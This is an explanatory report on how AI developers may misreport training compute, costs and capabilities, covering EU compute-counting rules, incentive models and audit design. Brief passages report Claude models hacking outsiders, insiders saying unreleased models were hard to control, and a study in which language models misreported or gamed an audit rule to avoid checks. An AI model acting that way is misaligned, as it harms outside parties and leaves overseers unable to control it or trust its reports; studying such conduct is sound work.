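# Misreporting of compute, costs and capabilities by AI developers to regulators and customers

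## What do AI developers report, and to whom?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, report how much computation went into their models, what the models cost and how well they perform on tests. Regulators rely on these figures to decide which models need oversight, customers to choose products, and investors to value companies. The developer holds most of the underlying records, such as chip logs, invoices and raw test results, so outsiders usually have to take the figures on trust. Misreporting means giving regulators, customers or investors a false or misleading picture.

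### The basic quantities

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Large models need far more. The research group Epoch AI puts the training compute of xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what 2.4 million A100s would perform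 in a week.

Inference is running a trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model produces so many answers that their total compute can be many times that of training. A company's "compute" can therefore mean the amount used for training or the amount used for inference, which may be very different.

Training cost is the money a developer spends to produce a model, and the figure depends on what the developer includes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of the few public breakdowns, IBM's estimate of $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model. The estimate includes $4 million for processing data, $2 million for trial runs to choose the training settings, $2 million for the final run of pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns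 from broad data), and $2 million for later refinement and related experiments. If IBM had counted only the final run, it could truthfully have reported a cost of $2 million.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Many are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that let readers compare models. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and developers report the share their model answers correctly.

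### Who receives which figures

| Audience | Where the figures appear | What they cover | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Notifications, technical documentation | Training compute, evaluation results, safeguards | FLOP, test scores |
| Customers | Model names, benchmark scores, token bills | Which model they are buying, how well it performs, how much of it they used | Percentages, tokens |
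| Investors | Accounts, prospectuses | Spending on compute, revenue, losses, future commitments | Dollars |
| The public | System cards, research papers, launch posts | Capabilities, safety tests, occasionally compute or cost | Mostly percentages |

The law determines what developers must report to regulators. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a developer must notify the European Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, a compute threshold above which extra duties apply.

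Customers see a model's name, its advertised scores and a bill. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

Developers give investors financial figures. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first publish a prospectus, and Anthropic published one in October 2026. In it, Anthropic reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared across all its work, and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

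Developers choose what to tell the public in launch posts, papers and system cards (documents that accompany a model and report its tests, capabilities and safeguards). Occasionally they disclose training compute. For example, the start-up Inflection reported a figure of 10²⁵ FLOP in the post announcing its Inflection-2 model.

Because the audiences receive different units, outsiders cannot simply lay one report beside another. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, ran into this when they compared what two companies had told investors in money with what Epoch AI had estimated for their models in FLOP. They converted one into the other with a formula:

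Cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches during a training run. Denain and Wu take it to be 15 to 35 percent in pre-training, and assume an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. For the Nvidia H800, the chip in their calculation, those ranges put the price of 10²⁵ FLOP between about $12 million and $56 million. A developer could therefore give a regulator and an investor two figures that look inconsistent although both are right. A false figure within that range could also go unnoticed.

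### False statements, selective accounting, omission and error

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a model's final pre-training run and another 4 × 10²⁴ to generate artificial training data and fine-tune the model. The EU counts all of this work, so the total is 12 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is above the EU threshold of 10 × 10²⁴, so the developer has to report the model.

If the company writes that all stages together took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and knows that they took more, it makes a false statement.

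If a developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute but counts only the final pre-training run, the figure is true under a narrow definition but misleads a reader who assumes a wider one. This selective accounting is harder to identify than a false statement because there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run. Other figures can be ambiguous in a similar way. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, since some developers rent most of theirs. A company could correctly report either number.

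Omission means that a company sends no form, or sends one with the compute line left blank. This misleads readers if a law requires the figure, or if the rest of the document gives them reason to think it is complete. A company that openly declines to publish a number leaves readers uninformed but doesn't mislead them.

An honest error can produce the same result as any of these. Suppose an engineer calculates the total from the speed of the chips and the length of the run, but uses the chips' 16-bit speed for a run that used 8-bit numbers. Chips work faster with 8-bit numbers. For the H800, Denain and Wu use 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 8-bit and 0.989 × 10¹⁵ for 16-bit. A true total of 12 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then come out as about 7.8 × 10²⁴, which rounds to 8 × 10²⁴, the same figure that the liar and the selective accountant wrote down.

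Calling misreporting "strategic" implies that someone chose the misleading figure for its effect on the reader. Outsiders can rarely observe that intent. Internal messages, drafts and testimony could establish it, but they stay inside the company unless a court, an investigator or a whistleblower reveals them. Outsiders can document discrepancies, such as two figures that are inconsistent or a figure that is no longer reported. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs is a mild example. In 2024 it disclosed the training compute of its flagship model, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, together with energy use and carbon emissions; in 2025 it disclosed none of the three. Wan and colleagues record the change but give no reason for it, and the reason may well be mundane. Most documented cases likewise establish a discrepancy but not the motive behind it.

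### How much developers disclose voluntarily

The most systematic record of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have compiled since 2023. They give each developer of large general-purpose ("foundation") models one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as disclosing the compute of its final training run. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in the latest edition, from December 2025, which scored 13 companies.

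Part of the fall since 2024 may come from changes to the test. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only 9 unchanged and made several of the others stricter. These changes don't explain as easily why fewer companies cooperated. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report on their own practices fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page. The number of companies fell from 14 to 7, although the researchers contacted more of them in 2025. One company that declined said that it did not consider itself an AI developer, another that such transparency does not suit a company that sells to businesses, and a third that its team was too busy.

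Compute is among the weakest areas, with developers earning an average of 26 percent of the available points. IBM and the business-software company Writer scored 100 percent. They were the only ones to disclose the compute used for the final training run, the total including research and development, and the cost of the model. DeepSeek came third with 44 percent. Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI each earned one point out of nine, for naming the company that supplied their compute. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, the models that took the most compute probably belong to the developers that disclose the least about it.

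Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may see compute as a competitive advantage and deliberately keep quiet about it. They also take the spread of the scores as a sign that disclosure is largely a choice, since nothing stopped IBM from publishing everything. This argument is limited, however, because IBM and Writer probably have less to lose than the largest developers if a rival learns how they spent their money. They put the cost of their models at $10 million and $7–8 million, which are tiny sums by the largest developers' standards.

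Capability results are much easier to find. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their flagship model, all except Midjourney, which makes images. But only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects skill or memory. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published what they found. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, since good capability scores help sell a model while a list of risks could help someone sue.

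The index measures whether a company discloses information, and its scorers do not audit what is disclosed. A developer that published a false figure for its training compute would presumably still earn the point for disclosing it.

Newer evidence supports the index's findings on the largest models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of an annual survey of the field, reports that developers no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. However, OpenAI, which scored zero on compute in the index, has published the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI could convert into an estimate of the company's computing capacity.

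When developers publish no usable figures for training compute, outsiders estimate it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had listed 33 models that it thought had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It rated its estimates as high-precision for only 9 of them, low-precision for 14 and speculative for 10. It could not rule out that another 22 models belonged on the list. For several language models, it had to estimate compute from benchmark scores. It used models with known compute to fit a curve relating compute to the score on each benchmark, then read off the compute that matched the score of the model whose compute was undisclosed. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The invented developer above understated its compute by a factor of 1.5, so outsiders using this method would probably not have detected the understatement.

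Denain and Wu write that companies "rarely disclose how they allocate their compute", and the best source they have found is stock-market listing documents. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to show investors what they spent on compute for research and development. Over the twelve months that Denain and Wu examined, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million. The final training runs of their released models accounted for an estimated 22.6 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024, when it spent about $5 billion, is 9.6 percent. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, but for each company, a "training cost" that covered only the final runs would leave out more than three-quarters of the compute spending on research and development.

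## When does a misleading report pay?

A developer can gain from understating or overstating a figure, depending on who reads it. The same distortion can help the developer with one audience and hurt the developer with another.

| Distortion | Main audience | Possible gain | What pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute too low | Regulators | Staying below a compute threshold | Investors like to see large computing resources |
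| Training cost too low | Investors, customers | Looking more efficient than rivals | A cheap process makes it harder to justify raising billions |
| Capability too high | Customers, investors | Sales, a higher valuation | Disappointed customers, attention from regulators |
| Dangerous capability too low | Regulators, the public | Fewer duties and delays | The same capability may be a selling point |
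| Danger too high | Legislators, the public | Rules that burden rivals | The rules also bind the developer, and customers may take fright |

Understating compute pays mainly for developers just above a threshold. EU law attaches extra duties at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that used 10.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP could report 9.9 × 10²⁴, a 2 percent change, and would normally save the full cost of those duties. A developer at 10²⁶ would have to hide more than nine-tenths of its compute for the same benefit, and would struggle to explain the gap as rounding.

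A low reported training cost impresses investors because it suggests skilled engineers and good future profits. It could also exempt a developer from some regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that many of the rules the company supports exempt firms with low revenue or low spending on training, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026).

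Overstating capabilities brings in customers and capital. The motive was unusually strong in September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* pointed out that every new capability could help justify a funding round or a commitment to build data centres. This gave both companies a reason to exaggerate, but it is not evidence that either did.

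A developer that plays down a dangerous capability may avoid safeguards, delays and public alarm. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic over a letter to Congress about incidents in which its Claude models hacked outsiders. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the letter attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and that Anthropic later walked it back. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly safety decisions, including delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The letter may have been an honest misjudgement that Anthropic corrected.

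### The charge that laboratories overstate danger

In autumn 2026 the leading American developers faced the opposite accusation, that they exaggerate the dangers of AI to obtain rules that hurt their competitors, which critics call regulatory capture. The dispute grew after *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, replied on September 13 that Anthropic and OpenAI should simply slow down if their unreleased models scared them. He wrote that insisting on their preferred regulation first would look like "another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026).

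Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that an audit costs about the same whatever the company's size, so a large developer can easily absorb the expense and a start-up cannot. A $5 million audit, for example, would take 0.01 percent of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales and half the revenue of one with $10 million. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that it keeps generic drugs off the market.

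Some critics say the danger is largely made up. Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, called the safety concerns of OpenAI and Anthropic "a big lie" meant to support their valuations before they went public (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). Sharka sells a competing product, and the two companies insist that their fears are real and come from private testing of models he has never seen. In November, Meta's former AI chief Yann LeCun accused Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei of "hyping the dangers" to outlaw open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (NDTV, *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*).

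Amodei had already said in July that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He also says the company supports the exemptions because it tries to design rules that slow the largest developers and favour smaller ones. This is a good answer for small start-ups, but a less complete one for open-weight developers large enough to fall under the rules, because Amodei wants mandatory safety testing (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*). These developers may find such tests harder to satisfy because they cannot withdraw a model or monitor its use after releasing its weights.

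A company can believe its warnings and still profit from the rules that follow. Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, attacked the push for regulation as a route to oligopoly but added that "safety is a real thing", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic investor criticises top tech firms for weaponising AI fear*. Regulation with high fixed costs would probably favour large companies. There is much weaker evidence that developers describe more danger than they observe. Sharka argues from experience of building AI systems, and Sacks concedes, "I don't see what you see in the lab."

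Insiders mostly complain of too little caution. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that more than two dozen sources described the two companies' unreleased models to Axios in November. Some of the sources said that keeping the models under control had become difficult or at times impossible. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, makes nearly the opposite accusation to Sharka's, saying in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that the industry had "lied" for too long by denying that the technology had risks.

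### One capability, two audiences

A model that finds security flaws in software can help companies repair them and criminals exploit them. Its developer therefore has a reason to advertise the skill to customers and to play it down to regulators. In August 2026 OpenAI said its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework. Kahn reports that OpenAI introduced new controls partly for that reason, and that some of its largest training runs stayed on hold in the meantime. OpenAI might have avoided some of that delay by giving the model a lower rating.

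A developer can satisfy both customers and regulators without stating a false number. It could advertise the score that a model reached with good tools and many attempts, and send the regulator the score from a single attempt without tools. The two tests differ in elicitation, the effort made to bring out the model's best performance. Each score would be correct for its test, but a regulator who took the lower one for the model's limit would be misled.

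Compute creates a similar conflict. A company may want investors to know how much hardware it has, but want a regulator to believe that its latest model needed little of it. Warnings about danger also conflict with sales. Sacks argued in the September post that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably, which gives developers a commercial reason both to make their models safer and to avoid exaggerating how unsafe they are.

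### The deterrence condition

Suppose a developer gains V from a false report if nobody detects it and loses L if somebody does, which happens with probability p. V includes the cost of any duties that the developer escapes. Preparing the false report costs C_false and preparing an honest one costs C_honest. The expected payoffs are:

False report: (1 − p)V − pL − C_false

Honest report: −C_honest

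Honesty pays at least as well when the second is no smaller than the first. Rearranged, that gives:

p(V + L) ≥ V + C_honest − C_false

If the two reports cost the same to prepare, the condition becomes:

p ≥ V ÷ (V + L)

If a false report is worth $50 million and the penalty is $1 million, the chance of detection must be at least 50/51, or about 98 percent, for the report not to pay. With a penalty of $50 million, the chance must be at least 50 percent, and with a penalty of $1.5 billion, only 50/1,550, or about 3 percent. Penalties this small and this large are both conceivable, since some laws set fixed maximum fines and others allow a percentage of worldwide turnover.

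The calculation assumes that a developer caught lying loses the V it hoped to gain. That fits a company that must then comply with the duties it tried to avoid. It fits less well if the company has already sold shares or signed contracts based on the false figure and can keep the money. The false report then yields V − pL, so lying is profitable unless p ≥ V/L. The $1.5 billion penalty still deters lying if the chance of detection is at least about 3 percent, but the $1 million penalty doesn't deter it even if detection is certain.

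The payoffs come from *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), which models two AI agents, a trader that proposes deals and a risk manager that checks them. This report extends the model to AI developers. The inequality printed in the paper swaps the two preparation costs, so a more expensive lie would need more detection to deter it. In the corrected version derived here, if forging consistent records costs $5 million more than honest reporting, the chance of detection needed to deter a misleading report with a $1 million penalty falls from 98 to 88 percent.

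### What the condition leaves out

Reputation can matter more than the fine. If exposure costs the developer $449 million in lost business on top of a $1 million fine, the chance of detection needed to deter misreporting drops from 98 to 10 percent. That lost business would be less than 1 percent of the $65 billion annual revenue rate that Bloomberg reported for Anthropic in August. A small start-up may have little reputation or money to lose, and it can't pay a penalty larger than its assets.

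Developers also report to the same regulators and customers repeatedly. A company caught once can expect closer checks on everything it files afterwards, which raises L. A company that files a false report must also keep its later reports consistent with it. But a regulator that depends on a company's cooperation may hesitate to punish it.

Employees can raise p without any audit. If 20 people know that a figure is false and each has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. That is more than enough to deter misreporting if the penalty is $1.5 billion, but far too little if it is $1 million. People who write a company's reports do sometimes speak out. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and publicly criticised the company, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture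 at the Labs is Broken*, although his complaint was about careless safety practice rather than false figures.

The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what is false. Suppose an auditor has a 50 percent chance of noticing that a developer counted only its final training run, but a court would call the figure false in only one in ten of those cases. The effective p is then 5 percent, so selective accounting may be safer for the developer than an outright lie. Vague definitions also weaken the incentive to be honest, because an honest developer may be penalised by mistake. If an honest developer has a 2 percent chance of receiving the $1.5 billion penalty, the detection rate needed to deter liars rises from 3.2 to 5.2 percent.

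A regulator can compare a reported FLOP count with chip logs, but it has no records for checking a forecast of catastrophe. Unless an exaggerated warning cites a specific test result, the probability of detection, p, is close to zero, so penalties do little to deter the exaggeration.

### Audits that developers can anticipate

So far p has been fixed, but a regulator chooses how often to inspect, and inspections cost money. Economists and mathematicians study this choice in inspection games, which began with arms control. Melvin Dresher analysed an early one in *A Sampling-Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), in which an inspector has only a few inspections to cover many opportunities to cheat.

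In a simple model, suppose an inspection costs $1 million, always exposes a false report and prevents $20 million of public harm. The developer will lie if the regulator never inspects, and the regulator will inspect if the developer always lies. In the only stable outcome, both choose at random. The regulator makes the developer indifferent between lying and honesty by inspecting with probability V/(V + L), where V is the developer's gain from an undetected lie and L is its loss if caught. The developer lies 5 percent of the time, because at that rate the expected harm from not inspecting equals the $1 million cost of inspecting. A larger penalty lets the regulator inspect less often but doesn't change how often the developer lies.

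The regulator does better if it can commit itself in advance, as Michael Maschler showed in *A Price Leadership Method for Solving the Inspector's Non-Constant-Sum Game* (1966). In the $1.5 billion example, lying would no longer pay if the regulator announced that it would inspect 4 percent of reports and then did so even when it expected to find nothing.

A regulator must also decide which reports to inspect. Robert Townsend studied a version of this problem in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). A borrower knows how well a business has done, and an investor can find out only by paying for a check. In the basic version, the best contract sets a fixed repayment, and the investor checks only when the borrower reports doing too badly to pay it. A regulator following the same rule would check the reports that a liar would want to make, which for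 training compute are totals below the threshold.

A regulator that examines only the models developers declare to be above the threshold gives developers a reason to under-report. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for language models, which were asked to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. A checker with a limited budget tested each part in proportion to its reported influence. The model could lose points on any test, even if its report was truthful, because the measurements were noisy. A model that reported zero influence for every part was never tested and lost no points. When the researchers spelled out the payoffs, commercial language models switched almost every time between reporting zero and reporting truthfully as the audit rule changed. A bonus for each reported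 part that the checker verified created a new problem, because the model could then gain by claiming influence for parts that had none.

Their remedy was to reserve some checks that do not depend on the report. The model was not designed for AI developers, but its logic applies to them if an audit takes up an honest company's time and may produce mistaken findings. If a regulator can audit 20 of 200 developers a year and picks only those that declare large models, a company that declares nothing faces no risk of an audit. If the regulator instead assigns 10 of those audits by lottery among all 200, that company faces a 5 percent chance. If the audit would find the undeclared model, this chance is enough to deter a lie worth $50 million when the penalty is $1.5 billion, but not when the penalty is $1 million.

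*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models the effort that an AI developer puts into reducing harms, rather than false statements. The auditor announces how it will divide its investigators' time among several kinds of harm, and how precise the statistics on each will be. Precision is limited because the auditor adds random noise to protect the privacy of the people in the data. The developer then works hardest on the harms that the auditor can see best.

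In Burnat and Davidson's example, three harms start at the same size, 1.0, but the first matters three times as much to society as each of the others. If the auditor treats them alike, the developer reduces each to 0.838. If the auditor instead gives the first harm 60 percent of its investigative capacity and most of the available precision, the developer reduces that harm to 0.687 but lets the other two rise to 0.952. Total harm, weighted by importance, still falls from 4.19 to 3.97, so an auditor that anticipates the shift can use it to reduce total harm. An auditor that looked only at the first harm would overestimate the improvement. Burnat and Davidson have so far tested the model only on synthetic data, with assumed costs for the developer's effort.

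## How is training compute counted?

Whether a developer has understated its training compute depends on which calculations the law requires it to include. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed rules. They explain how a developer should work out whether its model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

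### Two methods of calculation

Developers may choose their own method, and the European Commission describes two. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N · L · H · U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is the time for which they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second (an average if the developer used several types).
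- U is the chips' average utilisation, as a share of H.

One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model that was trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and the Commission assumes a utilisation of 50 percent. Multiplying the chip-hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, the peak speed and 0.5 gives about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If a developer adds chips partway through the run, it calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

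The architecture-based method starts from the model's design. For most large language models that use all their parameters, a short formula is enough:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

In the formula 6 × P × D, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A token that the model reads twice counts twice. The 6 is the approximate number of operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, added up over the two steps of training. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about 4 FLOP per parameter. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

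The short formula leaves out some of the computation used to relate the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. This usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, applied the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵.

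The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. The guidelines have no separate formula for these models, but their general rule is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, so parameters not used in a pass add nothing to the total. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters in P.

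Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP using only the active parameters, well below the EU threshold, but 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP using all of them, well above it. An outsider who knew only the total number of parameters could wrongly suspect an honest developer of hiding more than 90% of its compute. The hardware-based method avoids this problem because the chips do not run the inactive parts.

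The European Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. Experimental BitNet models replace most multiplications with simple additions, and Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for these models. They base that figure on the energy the operations use, not the number of operations. A developer that used 0.16 would report 38 times less compute, but this would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule.

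The two methods rarely agree exactly. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer could therefore get 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP from one method and 11.2 × 10²⁴ from the other, and be tempted to use the lower figure. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and that their geometric mean be compared with the threshold. In this example, the mean is about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold.

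### What the EU includes

The European Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. For that threshold, developers count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, they count cumulative compute, which as a general rule means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It includes:

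- pre-training and fine-tuning;
- generating synthetic data (training material written by an AI model) that is not publicly accessible, including any that the developer discards;
- training other models whose parameters the developer merges into the final model or uses as its starting point.

Developers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
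- failed experiments and exploratory research;
- training the parent model in distillation, where a "student" model learns to imitate a "parent" or "teacher";
- training reward models, which score another model's answers during its training;
- recomputation, in which chips delete intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later.

Some of these distinctions leave room for selective accounting. A developer that generates 100 samples of text and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, but it doesn't have to count the compute for a failed experiment if it discards all the output. It could therefore be tempted to describe its rejected samples as a failed experiment. It could also avoid counting the compute for synthetic data by publishing the data, since the Commission exempts public data on the grounds that it may be indistinguishable from other public material.

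The Commission expects developers to keep monitoring a model's total training compute after release. It treats later versions that the same developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a model released at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could cross the threshold a year later through further training.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens:

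6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The model appears to be below the threshold. But some of the training text was synthetic. To produce it, the developer had another model of the same size write 10 trillion tokens, kept the best and published none of them. Writing text requires only forward passes, so each token costs 2 FLOP per parameter instead of 6:

2 × (100 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

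The total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer has to notify the Commission. It would have to do so even if it had kept only one synthetic token in ten.

Now suppose the teacher model that wrote the text took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The EU total stays at 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the guidelines exclude the training of parent models and count only the compute used to write the text. Including the teacher's training would raise the total to 4.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times as much.

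The teacher is above the threshold, so the developer would normally have to report it separately. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer that never sold its teacher could argue that it had only one model to report.

### The 30 percent margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer's best judgement is that the true figure is within 30 percent of the reported one. Developers have to make their first estimate before the large pre-training run begins, when they can only predict how well the chips will perform.

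A reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP can therefore mean the true figure is anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 10.4 × 10²⁴. The model in the example is at the upper end of that range, so its developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ and be within the margin even though the model was over the threshold. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 14.3 × 10²⁴ leaves it unclear whether the model is over the threshold.

The margin is meant for uncertainty, so a developer that knows its total is 10.4 × 10²⁴ would be making a false statement if it reported 23 percent less. An engineer who expected the chips to reach 38.5 percent utilisation, when they reached 50 percent, would make an honest error of the same size. The Commission expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, which could help an investigator tell the two cases apart.

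### The case for counting more

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that narrow definitions invite developers to move work into whatever category is exempt. They propose seven principles:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that the developer spends on the project.
2. Leave out what others spent on open resources that the developer obtained for free.
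3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check.
6. Set independent thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

The guidelines are close to these principles on estimates, and they require developers to explain their method but not to itemise every activity. The two differ most on what to count. Casper and colleagues would include teacher models and discarded training runs, because a developer that trains five versions and sells the best one needed all five to find it. Their main example is DeepSeek, whose published cost for V3 left out the training of a teacher model. They would also close the loophole for published data by letting regulators count the compute used to create an open resource if the developer released it shortly before starting a new model, for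 instance within six months.

The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating one move for its training data took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and that training on the move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. Counting only the training step would leave out more than 99 percent of the compute.

### The case for counting less

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published a narrower proposal in 2024. According to Casper and colleagues, the Forum would count only end-to-end training and leave out recomputation and discarded branches. They object that this would let developers omit substantial parts of their work and point out that the Forum represents the industry's interests. The Commission also exempts recomputation and failed experiments, but counts private synthetic data.

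Heim and Koessler recommend the Forum's guidance and would count only pre-training. They argue that the known statistical relationships between compute and performance are based on pre-training. Fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. It is also awkward to measure, because developers and their customers may fine-tune the same model many times.

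The claim that later training uses little compute has become less accurate. In 2025, Erben and colleagues cited DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that used about 20 percent of its compute after pre-training. Heim and Koessler themselves report that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. This weakens the case for ignoring these improvements, but a wider count also has limits, because a change that makes a model far more capable might add only 1 percent to the FLOP total.

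There are better arguments for leaving out teacher models and synthetic data. If one teacher trains ten students, a wide count adds the teacher's 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to all ten totals, so even a tiny student would exceed the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues would also exclude synthetic text that other developers could reuse. An auditor may be unable to tell which parts of a dataset an AI wrote, and a company that buys such text should not get a lower total than one that makes its own. However, they acknowledge that a recital in the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in cumulative compute, so the Commission would have found it difficult to leave out.

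| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts | Counts | Excluded if reusable |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Counts | Excluded |
| Discarded training runs | Excluded | Counts | Excluded |
| Fine-tuning only for safety | Counts | Excluded | Counts |
| Evaluations | Excluded | Counts, unless only for safety | Excluded |

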